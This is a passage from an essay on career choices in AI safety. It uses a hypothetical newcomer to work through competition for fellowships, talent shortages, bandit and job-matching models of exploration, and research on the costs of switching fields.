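In the model, whoever loses the place contributes nothing. In practice that person may well find other useful work, so taking the place may add more than the model implies. Suppose Hanna would do 5.6 units of good in a job, and the runner-up would do 4.6 there or half as much elsewhere. If Hanna takes the job, the total is 5.6 + 2.3 = 7.9 units, compared with 4.6 if she stays out of the field. She therefore adds 3.3 units instead of the 1 unit she would add in the model.

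But Hanna could do useful work elsewhere too. If she would also do half as much good in her next-best option, the outcome if the runner-up gets the job is worth 4.6 + 2.8 = 7.4 units, and she adds only 0.5 by taking it. People who point out that displaced candidates find other useful work often forget that they could do the same. The runner-up's alternatives help Hanna's case only if they are better than hers, for example because the runner-up already holds another offer.

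### Places that grow with talent

The number of places isn't really fixed. MATS's *Summer 2025* lists 98 fellows and 57 mentors, and in summer 2026 the programme took about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors. MATS also added an autumn round in 2026 and now runs three a year, which would make about 360 places if each were the size of summer 2026.

Some employers would grow faster if they could find the people. In an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in May 2026, Todd gave the example of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which had about 30 promising projects but enough staff to start only one or two a quarter. In November 2026, Rodriguez also argued in *It's still up to us in 2027* that many safety organisations can't grow as fast as they need to because they can't find the right people, and that substantial funding is available for good projects.

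Someone who fills an extra place displaces nobody, so even a modest chance that a place is extra matters. If there is a 25% chance that Hanna's place is extra, her expected gain rises from 1 unit to about 2.1 units (0.25 × 5.6 + 0.75 × 1).

But it matters a lot who can fill the extra places. Rodriguez, like the hiring managers BlueDot asked, says organisations want people who can direct their own work, and adds that they should already understand the field. From 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, MATS concluded that the talent bottleneck makes employers extremely selective, which keeps promising candidates out, and that AI automation is raising the standard further. An employer can therefore have hundreds of applicants and still have an unfilled job. For Hanna, the growth in fellowships is probably more relevant than the growth in jobs, at least this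 year.

### Employers who choose imperfectly

MacKinlay assumes that employers never make mistakes. MATS has checked its own selection by comparing what it knew about applicants with the ratings that mentors later gave them. Application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three successive cohorts. Scores on CodeSignal, a commercial coding test, helped predict who got in but had essentially no relationship with how well fellows did afterwards. MATS's analysis recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it.

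These figures cover only admitted applicants, and they would probably look better if MATS could have rated everyone who applied. The ratings are also flawed, because mentors who like a fellow tend to score them highly on everything. Still, if selection explains 25% of the variation, a correlation of 0.5, then someone who beats the next candidate by one unit on the employer's score will be only about half a unit better in the job. Being selected therefore adds less than the exponential model implies, and it is weaker evidence that someone is exceptional.

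Noisy selection is also a reason to apply more than once. Returning applicants did better than first-timers at MATS, mostly because more of them passed the early stages. MATS can't yet say whether they had improved or whether stronger applicants were more likely to reapply. In the meantime, rejected applicants can try something easier to get into. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a post from August 2026, sorts programmes by track and by how ready an applicant should be. Such lists go out of date quickly. When one reader of Clay's post recommended SPAR as a less competitive option, another replied that it no longer was.

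### Shortages outside research

While many people compete for research fellowships, employers say they are short of other kinds of staff. According to Todd in May 2026, many of the organisations that 80,000 Hours surveyed said their main bottleneck was operations, which covers management, accounting, hiring, finding offices and everything else that keeps an organisation running. Communications was another large gap, and there was still a huge need for people in policy and government. Todd thought people could move into such roles within a couple of months, even without a background in AI.

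Other evidence points the same way, though none of it is very strong. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that experienced operations staff who know the field deeply are scarce, and that only a few dozen people worldwide decide on AI safety grants. It found only anecdotal support for the common belief that leaders and founders are scarce. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* found that advertisements for leaders most often combined management with operations, strategy or policy, and placed little weight on research and technical skills. Information security seemed very important at AI companies. However, employers may advertise for skills that are easy to find, so these advertisements don't show which skills are scarce.

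The most cited survey, Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, drew on 25 attendees of a meeting of effective altruism leaders. A shorter version sent to other organisations got only seven replies. Respondents said what the effective altruism community needed, which isn't quite the same as what AI safety needs. They put leadership, policy expertise and media skills near the top. Generalist research and software development came near the bottom, although many respondents still valued them.

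Employers may be adding to the competition by directing newcomers towards the same places. In *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, Barnes (2025) asked leaders how people should build their skills, and several named the same few programmes.

### Does the pipeline produce too many researchers?

Clay thinks the training system causes the mismatch. Nearly all entry programmes select for research, so people who would be better at something else either fail to get in or have to become researchers first. Newcomers see research fellowships as the recognised mark of success, so they keep applying for them instead of writing to organisations that need other help. Employers filling non-research jobs may also prefer people who have been through a research fellowship, because it shows commitment to the cause.

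Clay suggests that someone at the 94th percentile for research, who just misses a fellowship, could well be at the 99th percentile for government work or advocacy. For any one person this is unlikely. If the two abilities are unrelated, the chance of being in the top 1% at the other is 1%, and with a fairly strong correlation of 0.5 it is still only about 4%. But among 1,000 such people that would be about 40, a lot of good advocates for a small field to lose. So Clay's argument is a better reason for programmes to test for other skills than for a rejected researcher to assume they have them.

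Hiring managers who replied to the post disputed parts of it. Clay had asked readers to imagine two candidates for a senior management job: a safety researcher who had been promoted, and a manager with a business degree who had discovered AI safety later. One hiring manager would choose the researcher, but not because they doubted the other candidate's commitment. In their view, a technical person can learn to manage people adequately, but a manager without technical understanding can't easily learn enough to set a research team's priorities. A former civil servant agreed, having taught mathematics to non-technical staff and watched all of them drop out.

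This objection is convincing when applied to research managers. It is much weaker for accountants, press officers and people who draft legislation, who are among those employers say they can't find.

A shortage of operations staff also doesn't mean that beginners can easily get these jobs. Another reader had heard that organisations are reluctant to hire inexperienced operations staff because their mistakes can harm the whole organisation, while a weak research project mostly wastes a mentor's time. This would explain why the non-research fellowships can be the hardest to get into even though experienced people are scarce.

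### The case for an unusual role

Someone with research training may have an advantage in applying to run programmes, manage researchers or make grants, because few researchers apply for these roles. One technical researcher nearly turned down a job co-directing the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, but left technical research to take it in 2024 and a year later was managing hiring and programmes at a larger organisation. The researcher judged the move at least ten times as good as the alternative, and argued that many applicants for research posts understand how research works, but few applicants for these other roles do.

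This is one person's account of their own success. Two readers asked how many people apply for such roles, but got no figures. They suspected the roles might be just as competitive, because applicants don't need a technical background. MATS's founding and field-building track, launched in autumn 2026, should eventually provide application figures.

Strong researchers are also scarce, and Todd would still welcome more of them. Very few of the people Clay spoke to saw the number of researchers as the biggest bottleneck, but a small number said the field still needs more exceptional ones. The heavy-tailed version of the model would predict this, because in that version the best applicant is worth many ordinary ones, however many people apply. Someone with good evidence of being that applicant, for example because a mentor who has seen many fellows wants to hire them, should probably disregard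 how many others are applying.

Hanna has no such evidence. Before she chooses between, for example, an evaluations fellowship and a job running a governance programme, she could ask each organisation how many serious candidates it had last time and what it would do if none of this year's were good enough. If it would leave the post empty, she would add everything she does there, because no one else would be doing the work.

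## Why can trying several areas first be rational?

Hanna's estimates of how well she would do in each area are still rough, and working in one for a while would improve them. But if the area turns out not to suit her, she could have spent that time doing useful work elsewhere. Whether a trial is worth the time depends on how good the area might be and how long she will have to use what she learns.

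### What a trial year is worth

Suppose Hanna would do 1 unit of good a year in an area she already knows. In a new area, she has a 25% chance of doing 3 units a year and a 75% chance of doing only 0.2, and trying it for one year would show her which. The average for the new area is 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.9 units a year, so it looks slightly worse.

If she had to choose one area for good, she should take the one she knows. But if she can go back after a disappointing year, she will do either 3 units or 1 in every later year, and never 0.2 again. Over ten years, trying the new area first gives an average of

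0.9 + 9 × (0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1) = 14.4

units, compared with 10 if she never tries it. Over two years she would average 2.4 units instead of 2. With only one year left, she would get 0.9 instead of 1, because she would have no time to use what she had learned.

So by doing the trial, she loses 0.1 units in the first year and gains an average of 0.5 in each later year. Decision theorists call the benefit of choosing with better knowledge the value of information.

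Moving back may also lose her some time and reputation. If that loss is equivalent to 0.5 units, a 75% chance of moving back takes 0.375 off the average. Over two years that leaves 2.025 units, so the gain from trying the new area almost disappears. Over ten years it leaves about 14.0, and the trial is still clearly worthwhile. An option that looks worse on average can therefore be the better first choice if its value is uncertain, the choice can be reversed and enough time remains.

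80,000 Hours' *Career exploration*, an older article that uses job data from 2014, gives similar conditions. The best paths to try are those that might be much better than the person's current best guess, that they are unsure about, and that they can learn about fairly quickly. Many people who asked 80,000 Hours for advice were tempted to try a corporate job, such as accounting or consulting. But they were usually already fairly sure it wasn't their best long-term path, so trying it wouldn't have taught them much.

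The article also argues that ten years of searching would be worthwhile if it led to a path ten times as good, because the remaining 30 years would then achieve as much as 300 on the old path. This assumes that the search succeeds and that paths differ tenfold. A tenfold difference is more believable between whole careers than between two areas of AI safety.

### Bandits and the Gittins index

Mathematicians study this kind of choice as the multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and can play only one at a time. Playing the machine that seems best so far is exploitation, while playing another one to learn about it is exploration.

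Gittins and Jones solved an important version of the problem in 1974. They assigned each option a number, now called the Gittins index, which depends only on that option and on how much the future counts. Scully and Terenin (2025) explain in *The Gittins Index* that the idea is to compare each uncertain option with an equally attractive certain one. Heckman (2021), in *Gittins Index, Pandora's Box, and Miller's Model of Learning and Labor Market*, describes the index as a fair "surrender price" for a project, provided the offer stays open while the owner continues the project.

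In Hanna's case, the index is the yearly output x that the known area would need for her to be indifferent about trying the new one. Over ten years, that means

10x = 0.9 + 9 × (0.25 × 3 + 0.75x)

which gives x ≈ 2.35. So although the new area averages only 0.9 units, she should try it first unless the known area offers more than 2.35. The figure falls to 1.95 with five years left, 1.32 with two and 0.9 with one.

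Heckman's slides also define the index a second way, as the average output per year in the new area, counting only the years she would spend there if she left at the best time. She would spend one year there for certain and another nine if it went well, or 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 3.25 years on average. Her total output there would average 0.9 + 0.25 × 27 = 7.65 units of good, and 7.65 / 3.25 is again 2.35. The index is so high because she would leave early in the bad case, so most of her time there would be in the good one.

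Gittins and Jones proved that always choosing the option with the highest index is the best possible strategy under four conditions: learning about one option reveals nothing about the others, options stay the same while nobody uses them, there is no fixed end date, and each period counts for a constant fraction of the one before. Hanna's ten-year career breaks the last two conditions, but the index would also be 2.35 if her career had no fixed length and a 10% chance of ending after each year.

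The index can also show which of several areas to try first. Scully and Terenin use an example with boxes of unknown value, and Heckman's slides note that the boxes could be occupations or college majors. Suppose Hanna has an offer worth 10 and can test two other areas before choosing a single area to work in. Each test reduces the value she ends up with by 1. Area A has a 50% chance of being worth 14 and area B has a 20% chance of being worth 18; otherwise, each is worth nothing.

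If she could test only one area, she should test A, which would give her 11 on average, compared with 10.6 for B. But she can still test the other area if the first test fails, so she should start with B, which gives her 11.4 on average, compared with 11.3 for starting with A. If she started with A and it turned out well, she would stop at 14 and never find out whether B was worth 18. The indices, 13 for B and 12 for A, correctly put B first. The difference is small here, but Scully and Terenin note that in other examples, looking only one test ahead can be worse by any amount.

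80,000 Hours recommends a rougher version of the same strategy that needs no equations. It suggests ranking paths by how much good they would do if things went unusually well, for example in the best 10% of cases, then trying one of the top paths and moving to the next if it isn't going that well. This avoids the mistake of comparing only averages, but it ignores how likely the good case is, so someone could spend years on a series of long shots. 80,000 Hours suggests using the best 5% of cases at the start of a career and moving towards the most likely outcomes later.

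Real careers don't meet the conditions of the theorem, partly because changing area has a cost. Banks and Sundaram (1994), in *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index*, proved that once switching has a cost, no index of this kind can always give the right answer, even if every switch costs the same. Suppose Hanna works in evaluations and is thinking of leaving. The cost of coming back matters if she would move to an area that might disappoint her, but not if she would move to a post she was sure to keep. Her reasons for staying therefore depend on what else she could do, which an index based on evaluations alone can't take into account.

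Work that she has to do only once is less of a problem. The index still works in the box example, where testing an area takes effort but returning to it does not. Learning linear algebra for interpretability is mostly one-time work, but she would have to catch up with a field every time she came back to it after two years away.

Scully and Terenin list two other complications that apply to careers. People can take a job without trying it first, and success in one option can make success in a related one more likely. The index is then not always optimal, but they argue that it often remains a good guide. Hanna can't estimate any of these numbers precisely, so the useful part for her is the comparison between an uncertain area and a certain alternative.

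### Why the 37% rule fits badly

A more famous result specifies how long to explore. In the secretary problem, an employer interviews candidates in random order and has to accept or reject each one on the spot. To maximize the chance of hiring the best candidate, the employer should reject the first 37% and then take the first one who is better than all of those.

The World Economic Forum's *Looking for the ideal job?* (2016) applied the 37% rule to job hunting, based on the work of Brian Christian, who co-wrote a book on using computer science to make decisions. Under the rule, the first 37% of the search only sets a standard, and the searcher may not find anything better until much later. The article was therefore not quite right to describe the best option as the one found 37% of the way through.

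Exploring for 37% of a 40-year career would take nearly 15 years. 80,000 Hours gives several reasons why this is too long. The secretary problem assumes that exploring has no downside. It also treats the second-best option as a complete failure, although for most people the second-best area would be nearly as good as the best. And it assumes that the searcher knows nothing in advance about how good the options are.

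Another assumption, that the employer can never go back to a rejected candidate, makes the rule's exploration period too short. Under the original rules, Hanna's best strategy with three areas would be to reject the first, take the second if it is better than the first, and otherwise take the third. She would end up in the best area half the time. In reality she could try all three and return to whichever suited her best.

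80,000 Hours thinks that allowing people to go back probably doesn't offset the other problems. It thinks people focused on impact can reasonably make exploration a top priority for 5–20% of their careers, or two to eight years. That range is a judgement about entire careers, so Hanna shouldn't use it to decide how long to spend choosing between areas of AI safety. The current 80,000 Hours guide has a more useful rule, which is to investigate less when a decision is easy to reverse.

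### Job-matching models

Economists have used similar reasoning to explain why young workers change jobs so often. *Notes on “A Theory of Job Shopping”* (Heckman, 2023) works through Johnson's 1978 model, in which a person works for two periods and can change occupation between them at no cost. Income in each occupation depends partly on general ability and partly on how well the person suits that occupation, and the person knows neither at the start.

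If two occupations pay the same on average, the model predicts that people will start in the one where pay varies more. Suppose, for illustration, that areas A and B both average 10 units of output a year, with a standard deviation of 2 in A and 5 in B. Hanna starts in one, stays if she does better than average, and otherwise moves to the other. If her results in the two areas are unrelated, her expected output in the second year is

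10 + 0.4 × standard deviation of the area where she starts

which comes to 12.0 if she starts in B and 10.8 if she starts in A. (The 0.4 is 1/√(2π), from the bell curve.) She keeps the good surprises and escapes the bad ones, so she gains more where the surprises are bigger.

The gain is smaller if general ability affects her results in both areas. If the correlation between those results is 0.5, starting in B gives her 11.6 in the second year instead of 12.0, because a bad year in B is also a bad sign for A. Results in different AI safety areas are probably correlated too. Someone who struggles to find the fault in an evaluation may struggle with an interpretability experiment for the same reason.

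Heckman stresses that the variation has to be in what people would really earn, not in how accurately they can measure it. This matters for theory research, where one person may have a breakthrough and another of equal ability may have nothing to show. If the difference is luck that changes from year to year, a good first year is weak evidence about the second, and the wide spread in results is no reason to start with theory.

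Jovanovic's 1979 model and Miller's 1984 model focus on what people learn about a particular job or occupation and leave out general ability. In Jovanovic's model, workers learn from their output how well they suit a job, and leave if the match looks poor. Miller treated occupations as the arms of a multi-armed bandit, so Heckman can solve the model with the Gittins index. Johnson's and Miller's models predict that people will try uncertain jobs first, but Jovanovic's doesn't because every new job in it looks equally promising in advance. Jovanovic's and Miller's models both predict that people will move less often as they gain experience, because more of them will have found work that suits them.

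Real careers follow this basic pattern. In older US data, the economists Robert Topel and Michael Ward found that men who finished their education at high school changed jobs about ten times in a 40-year career. About two thirds of those changes, and of their lifetime wage growth, came in the first ten years. In *Learning and Occupational Sorting*, James estimates that by age 28, finding more suitable occupations raises workers' total wages by about as much as an extra year of education for everyone would. That gain is useful but much smaller than the threefold differences in Hanna's example.

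These patterns don't prove the models are right, since young people also have fewer commitments and would probably move more for that reason alone. *Wage and Job Mobility of Young Workers*, which used a survey of young American men, found that the quality of the match between worker and firm explained almost as much of the variation in new workers' wages as lasting differences between workers did. But match quality couldn't explain why people left after more than two or three years. If research is similar, people learn most of what a job can teach them about their fit fairly early, and later moves need a different explanation.

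### Fit and area value

The models assume that people learn an option's value by trying it, which is mostly true of fit. In a year of governance research, Hanna would learn a lot about whether she can draft a useful proposal and tolerate the meetings, but little about whether governance research reduces the risk from AI, which people with years of experience still dispute.

In the earlier example, Hanna would do better to stay where she is if all the uncertainty were about the area instead of her, and a trial told her nothing about it. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the new area addresses a serious problem. She would do 3 units of good a year there if it does and 0.2 if it doesn't, or 0.9 on average. If she tries it for a year and then goes back, she can expect to do 9.9 units over ten years, compared with 10 if she stays.

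Now suppose the field as a whole finds out within that year. Hanna can read the results wherever she works. She should therefore spend the year in the known area and move only if the news is good, which gives her

1 + 9 × (0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1) = 14.5

units on average. This is slightly more than the 14.4 she would get by trying the new area herself.

The distinction isn't perfect. People inside an area hear about failed projects that nobody publishes, and they are better able to judge whether a result is solid. But they also have a personal stake in believing their work matters. Hanna could get much of the same information by asking several researchers what has failed lately and reading their critics.

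So she should try out an area mainly when she doubts her fit for it, and read and talk to people when she doubts its value. If she thinks she would be good at interpretability but isn't sure it will ever work on advanced models, a three-month interpretability project would test her fit rather than resolve that doubt.

### Skills, noisy trials and closed options

People get better with practice, so Hanna also loses a year of learning if she spends a year in the wrong area. Suppose her output in any area grows by 10% with each year of experience there. Staying in the known area for ten years would then give her 15.9 units. If she tried the new area first and it went badly, she would end up with 13.8, so she would lose about 2.2 units instead of the 0.8 she would lose without this growth. But her skills would also grow if the trial went well. Her average from trying first is 22.3 units, about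 40% more than if she stayed. Without growth the advantage was 44%, so the value of practice is only a weak argument against one early trial, though it is a stronger one against a long series of them.

A beginner may also produce nothing useful in the first year. In *The career and the community*, a 2019 post to the effective altruism community, Ngo guessed that new graduates typically take between six months and two years in their first job to become a net benefit, because they take up supervisors' time. Ngo called the guess very uninformed. If Hanna produces nothing in her first year in any area, trying the new one still produces more over ten years, an average of 12.75 units compared with 9. Over two years it now produces less, an average of 0.75 units compared with 1, because going back would mean a second unproductive year. Someone who expects AI systems to take over most research within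 a few years should therefore be more careful about starting again.

Trials can also be misleading. Suppose a trial has an 80% chance of correctly showing whether the new area suits Hanna. If the result is good, there is a 57% chance that the area suits her, and staying would give her an average of 1.8 units a year. If the result is bad, she should go back. Overall, she can expect 1.28 units in each year after the trial, compared with 1.5 if the trial were always right.

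The table compares that less accurate trial, at two different lengths, with a perfect trial lasting a year. All the figures are illustrative.

| Strategy | Average over 2 years | Average over 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the known area | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| One-year trial, always right | 2.4 | 14.4 |
| One-year trial, right 80% of the time | 2.2 | 12.4 |
| Three-month trial, right 80% of the time | 2.5 | 12.7 |

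If Hanna has only two years left, the short trial that is sometimes wrong is better than the year-long trial that is always right, because she can use the answer sooner. If she has ten years left, the year-long trial's accuracy is worth the wait. She could also start with a short trial and extend it if it goes well.

Finally, unlike in the models, options can disappear. 80,000 Hours warns about careers with an "elevator" structure, in which people who leave the standard track find it hard to get back on. Its main example is academia, where someone who does something else after a doctorate may struggle to return, although this is easier in computer science and economics. It suggests trying the more reversible option first, such as business before a nonprofit, because moving in that direction is easier than moving back. Graduate school can also put people back on a standard track after an unusual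 job.

In the original example, trying the new area can be worthwhile even if Hanna isn't certain she can go back. Suppose that if the new area disappoints her and she can't return, she is stuck there at 0.2 units a year. Over ten years, trying it is still better on average if her chance of being able to return is above 19%. Over two years, the chance has to be above 33%. So a small risk of losing her old place isn't a good reason to avoid a trial. But these thresholds are based on average outcomes, and a good average wouldn't help Hanna if she got stuck at 0.2 units a year and was also short of money.

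### Spreading people across areas

So far Hanna has been choosing alone. A field with many people can try several areas at once, which changes which choices are best.

Suppose ten newcomers are in Hanna's position, and they are again unsure whether the new area matters, so the answer is the same for all of them. If all ten stay in the known area for ten years, they do 100 units of good in total. If all ten try the new area for a year and learn the answer, their total is 144 on average. If one person's work is enough to find out, and the other nine stay in the known area until they can follow the results, the average total rises to 144.9, because the group learns the same thing with one person exploring instead of ten.

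Each of the ten would also do slightly better by letting someone else go first, ending up with 14.5 units instead of 14.4. But if they all wait, nobody learns anything and each ends up with only 10 units. In practice, a team needs several years to find out whether an area works, which makes waiting more tempting. This is a reason for funders to support a few people in areas that most newcomers would sensibly avoid.

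Spreading out can also help when nobody expects to learn anything soon. Suppose one of two approaches will turn out to work, with a 60% chance that it is A and a 40% chance that it is B. If every extra person adds the same amount, all ten newcomers should choose A. But suppose returns diminish, so that the value of the work on the right approach is the square root of the number of people on it. With all ten on A, the expected value is 0.6 × √10 = 1.90. With seven on A and three on B, it is

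0.6 × √7 + 0.4 × √3 = 2.28

which is 20% more, even though three people are working on what everyone agrees is the less likely approach.

If the other nine were all working on A, Hanna would add about 0.10 by joining them and 0.40 by starting on B. So she can agree with them that A is more promising and still do more good by choosing B. This depends entirely on returns falling quickly as more people join. They may fall only slowly in a large field, as 80,000 Hours suspected in 2018. If so, the more promising area remains the better choice unless the alternative is nearly empty.

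In the 2019 post, Ngo worried that the effective altruism community wasn't spreading out enough. Each organisation had a reason to encourage as many people as possible to apply, and newcomers could take the number of applicants as evidence that the jobs were a good idea. Ngo also pointed out that 80,000 Hours hadn't recommended politics until a few years earlier. If everyone who might have gone into politics had already changed careers, nobody would have been in a position to notice when a political campaign could succeed. Ngo wanted people working "all over the place" partly to protect the community against such mistakes in its own advice.

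Ngo described many of the post's claims as unsubstantiated and said the community's greatest strength was its ability to coordinate. By 2023, Ngo was telling newcomers to AI safety to choose mainly by personal fit. If people's talents differ, that advice spreads them across research areas without anyone planning it, but it works less well if newcomers are all good at the same things.

Hanna will still usually get more research done by working in one area at a time. Suppose a researcher has 40 hours a week and needs 10 of them to keep up with each area. Two people who both split their time between interpretability and governance would each have 20 hours left for research. If each took one area, they would each have 30, and the field would still have people in both. Splitting her time makes sense mainly for projects that need both kinds of knowledge, or for a few months while she finds out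 which area suits her.

Hedging also protects the individual researcher, which spreading people across the field doesn't do. If evaluations work turns out to be useless, the field still has its governance researchers, but Hanna may have spent five years on skills that nobody wants. She could reduce that risk by choosing projects that also improve her programming, which software firms would pay for, instead of keeping up a second research area. 80,000 Hours advises people to have a backup plan before they try a long shot, because the case for long shots assumes that people who fail lose only the time they spent trying. For Hanna, who has six months of savings, a backup plan probably means applying for ordinary software jobs before the money runs out.

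## What happened to people who explored or switched?

In the models, trying an uncertain area is worthwhile if enough time remains and moving doesn't set the person back too much. Records of real careers give some idea of how much moving has set people back. Most cover scientists, because published papers show what each person worked on, when, and how often it was cited. The results seem to conflict. Scientists who moved far from their earlier work mostly did worse, while those who made frequent short moves, or explored and then settled, mostly did better.

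### The cost of moving far

The largest study, *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025), analysed 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents. It found that the impact of new work falls steeply as researchers move further from their previous work.

For papers, they measured that distance by the journals a researcher cites. They counted how often each journal appears in the new paper's references, did the same for the researcher's papers from the previous three years, and compared the two lists of counts:

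distance = 1 − (new · earlier) / (‖new‖ × ‖earlier‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors. The distance is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions and 1 if it cites none of the old ones. Suppose a researcher's earlier papers cite journal A 30 times and journal B 40 times. A new paper that cites A four times and B three times has a distance of 0.04. One that cites B three times and a new journal, C, four times has a distance of 0.52.

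The penalty appears in nearly every field of science and patenting and at different career stages, and it has grown over the past five decades. Papers further from a researcher's earlier work are also less likely to get published. One possible explanation is that people move when their work is going badly, and that the move itself doesn't lower their impact. To check this, Hill and colleagues looked at unexpected events, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, that pushed researchers out of an area or drew them into a new one. The penalty was still substantial, which makes this explanation less likely, although researchers decided for themselves whether to work on COVID-19.

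An evaluator for The Unjournal (2025), which publishes independent reviews of research, praised the data but thought the study paid too little attention to the benefits of pivoting. They also suggested that the timing of rewards might explain some of the penalty, and questioned the use of journals instead of fields.

A further problem for someone choosing a career is that the main measure compares each paper only with the researcher's work from the previous three years. If Hanna moved to governance research and stayed, her first paper there would count as a large move, but a paper in her fifth year would count as a small one. Any later benefits of the move would then be credited to staying put. Hill and colleagues also calculated distances from all of a researcher's earlier work, which makes a past move count for longer. But the basic comparison is still between papers, so it can't show whether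 someone who moved once did better over the next 20 years.

### Changing discipline at the start

Established scientists may lose contacts, reputation and specialist knowledge when they change research areas, but Hanna has no published work and little of any of these to lose.

Even so, switching seems to put beginners at some disadvantage. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) studied 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at one large American research university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant was trying to enter a different subject from their last degree. They measured the distance between two subjects by how much the wording of research abstracts differs between them. The distance is 0.07 from computer hardware to theoretical computer science, 0.32 from physics to astronomy, and 0.64 from psychology to neuroscience.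 The average among people who changed subject was 0.305.

These applicants had slightly lower undergraduate grades. After controlling for grades, test scores, university rank, research experience and demographic characteristics, a change of average size lowered the chance of admission by 0.80 percentage points, a relative fall of 5.3% from the overall rate of 15.0%. A grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale had about the same effect.

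Among enrolled students who hadn't yet graduated, those who made a subject change of average size were 10.7% less likely to graduate in any given month than those who stayed in their subject. For example, if 80% of the students who stayed graduated within seven years, about 76% of those who changed would do so. The 10.7% estimate is imprecise, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 19%.

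Those who changed subject published about as much as those who didn't and were cited about as often. They weren't reliably more likely to be in the top 20% of their year either, so there is no sign that a few great successes made up for the lower graduation rate. But Xiang and colleagues could compare only admitted applicants who chose to attend. If admissions committees reject the applicants least likely to succeed in a new subject, the real penalty after enrolment may be larger.

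A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new field may help. The estimated admission penalty per unit of distance was 0.035 without one and 0.009 with one, a reduction of about three quarters. Under the main measure of changing subject, the uncertainty around that reduction is wide enough to include no benefit, but the reduction was statistically significant under two other measures. Having a recommender in the new field may also be a sign that the applicant has already worked there, and the committee could be valuing that experience rather than the recommendation.

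Having a degree in a different subject may count against an applicant almost regardless of how different it is. In a simple comparison with other applicants to the same programme in the same year, people making smaller moves had a penalty of 1.43 percentage points and those making larger moves 1.17. The margins of error overlap, so the two penalties may be equal. If the penalty instead grows in a straight line with distance, it would be about 0.2 points for moving from hardware to theoretical computer science and about 1.7 for moving from psychology to neuroscience. The straight-line estimate may therefore understate the penalty for short moves.

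All these disadvantages are small compared with the differences in fit discussed earlier. Suppose Hanna applies for a doctorate in public policy instead of computer science, and the average figures hold for her. Her chance of admission falls from 15.0% to 14.2%, and her chance of finishing within seven years falls from 80% to 76%. The policy degree would have to be only about 11% more valuable to her to make up for both drops.

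### Frequent moves and long moves

A scientist who moves to a distant field once has a very different career from one who shifts topic slightly every year. Studies that measure only how often people switch don't distinguish the two.

Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, studied 3,420 physicists who had each published at least 50 papers in American Physical Society journals. They linked two of a physicist's papers if both cited at least one of the same works, then treated each tight cluster of linked papers as a topic. Half of the physicists had more than 70% of their papers in their three largest topics.

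The most productive tenth of these physicists switched topics less often than the rest in the first 12 years of their careers, and more often after that. The physicists with the most citations per paper switched less throughout their careers. Taken at face value, the results suggest that a newcomer should concentrate first and branch out later, which is nearly the opposite of the advice drawn from the bandit models.

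But Zeng and colleagues counted a switch whenever two consecutive papers belonged to different topics. Suppose one physicist writes four papers on topic A and then four on topic B, while another alternates between the two. The first switches once in seven chances and the second all seven times, although both have tried exactly two topics. A high switching rate can therefore mean that someone is dividing their attention, which slows work down for the reason that Hanna would lose research time by keeping up with two areas at once. The sample also consists of survivors. People who tried several topics early and then found a better career elsewhere never reached 50 papers, and neither did people who concentrated on a topic that went nowhere. (The results were similar for 15,373 physicists with at least 20 papers, but that still leaves out most people who start a research career.)

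Successful scientists may also explore less because they have less reason to leave a topic. Yang, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact*, tested this with data from the same journals on 25,245 physicists who had published at least ten papers. Over whole careers, those who explored more had fewer citations per paper. But this relationship almost disappeared among physicists whose papers had done about equally well in their first ten years.

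The researchers then measured how often scientists explored new areas and, separately, how far they moved. A paper counted as exploratory if it covered at least one area missing from the author's previous five papers. The distance between topics depended on how closely connected they were in the literature as a whole, so a move from statistics to machine learning counted as shorter than one from acoustics to lasers. The researchers split scientists at the midpoint of each measure to form four groups.

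| Moves in the early career | Share of physicists | Citations per later paper |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent and short | 14% | Highest |
| Frequent and long | 36% | Middle |
| Rare and short | 36% | Middle |
| Rare and long | 14% | Lowest |

The groups differ in other ways, so Yang and colleagues weighted the scientists to make them comparable in past success, number of papers, starting year and first area. When they split each career at the end of the fourth year, scientists who made frequent short moves later got about 19% more citations per paper than those who made rare long ones, and about 10% more than everyone else combined. The same pattern appeared in chemistry and biomedicine.

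This largely reconciles the earlier results. Hill and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both found a penalty for moving to more distant topics. Yang and colleagues also found that physicists who explored more often went on to get more citations per paper, after allowing for past success, number of papers, and starting year and area. But people who explore often also tend to go further, which counts against them. The benefit of exploring often doesn't contradict Zeng and colleagues' finding on early output, because Yang and colleagues measured citations per paper, not the number of papers. A beginner who keeps moving to neighbouring topics may well publish less at first.

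It is less clear whether someone can adopt this pattern on purpose. Physicists who changed from rare long moves to frequent short ones after their tenth year got 34% more citations per paper than similar scientists who kept to their old pattern, while those who changed in the opposite direction got 26% fewer. Yang and colleagues suspect that these changes were deliberate, but they don't claim to have proved that the change caused the gain. A new grant could lead someone to change how they choose topics and also pay for better research.

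### When the field itself moves

Staying close to earlier work is safest when the field changes little. AI safety has changed, and the nearest parallel is probably what happened to machine learning researchers after 2012. That year a neural network called AlexNet made a breakthrough in image recognition, and within a decade deep learning had displaced many of the statistical methods researchers had built their careers on.

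*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) tracked 5,359 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two leading machine learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012. It followed their papers at the two conferences until 2022. For each year, a language model scored how similar a researcher's new papers were to their earlier ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was about 41.

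After 2012, when researchers' new work was ten points less similar to their old work, their papers ranked about 1.8 percentile points higher in citations among papers from the same conference and year. These researchers also published about 0.28 fewer papers a year at the two conferences. Before 2013, similarity had no clear relationship with citations.

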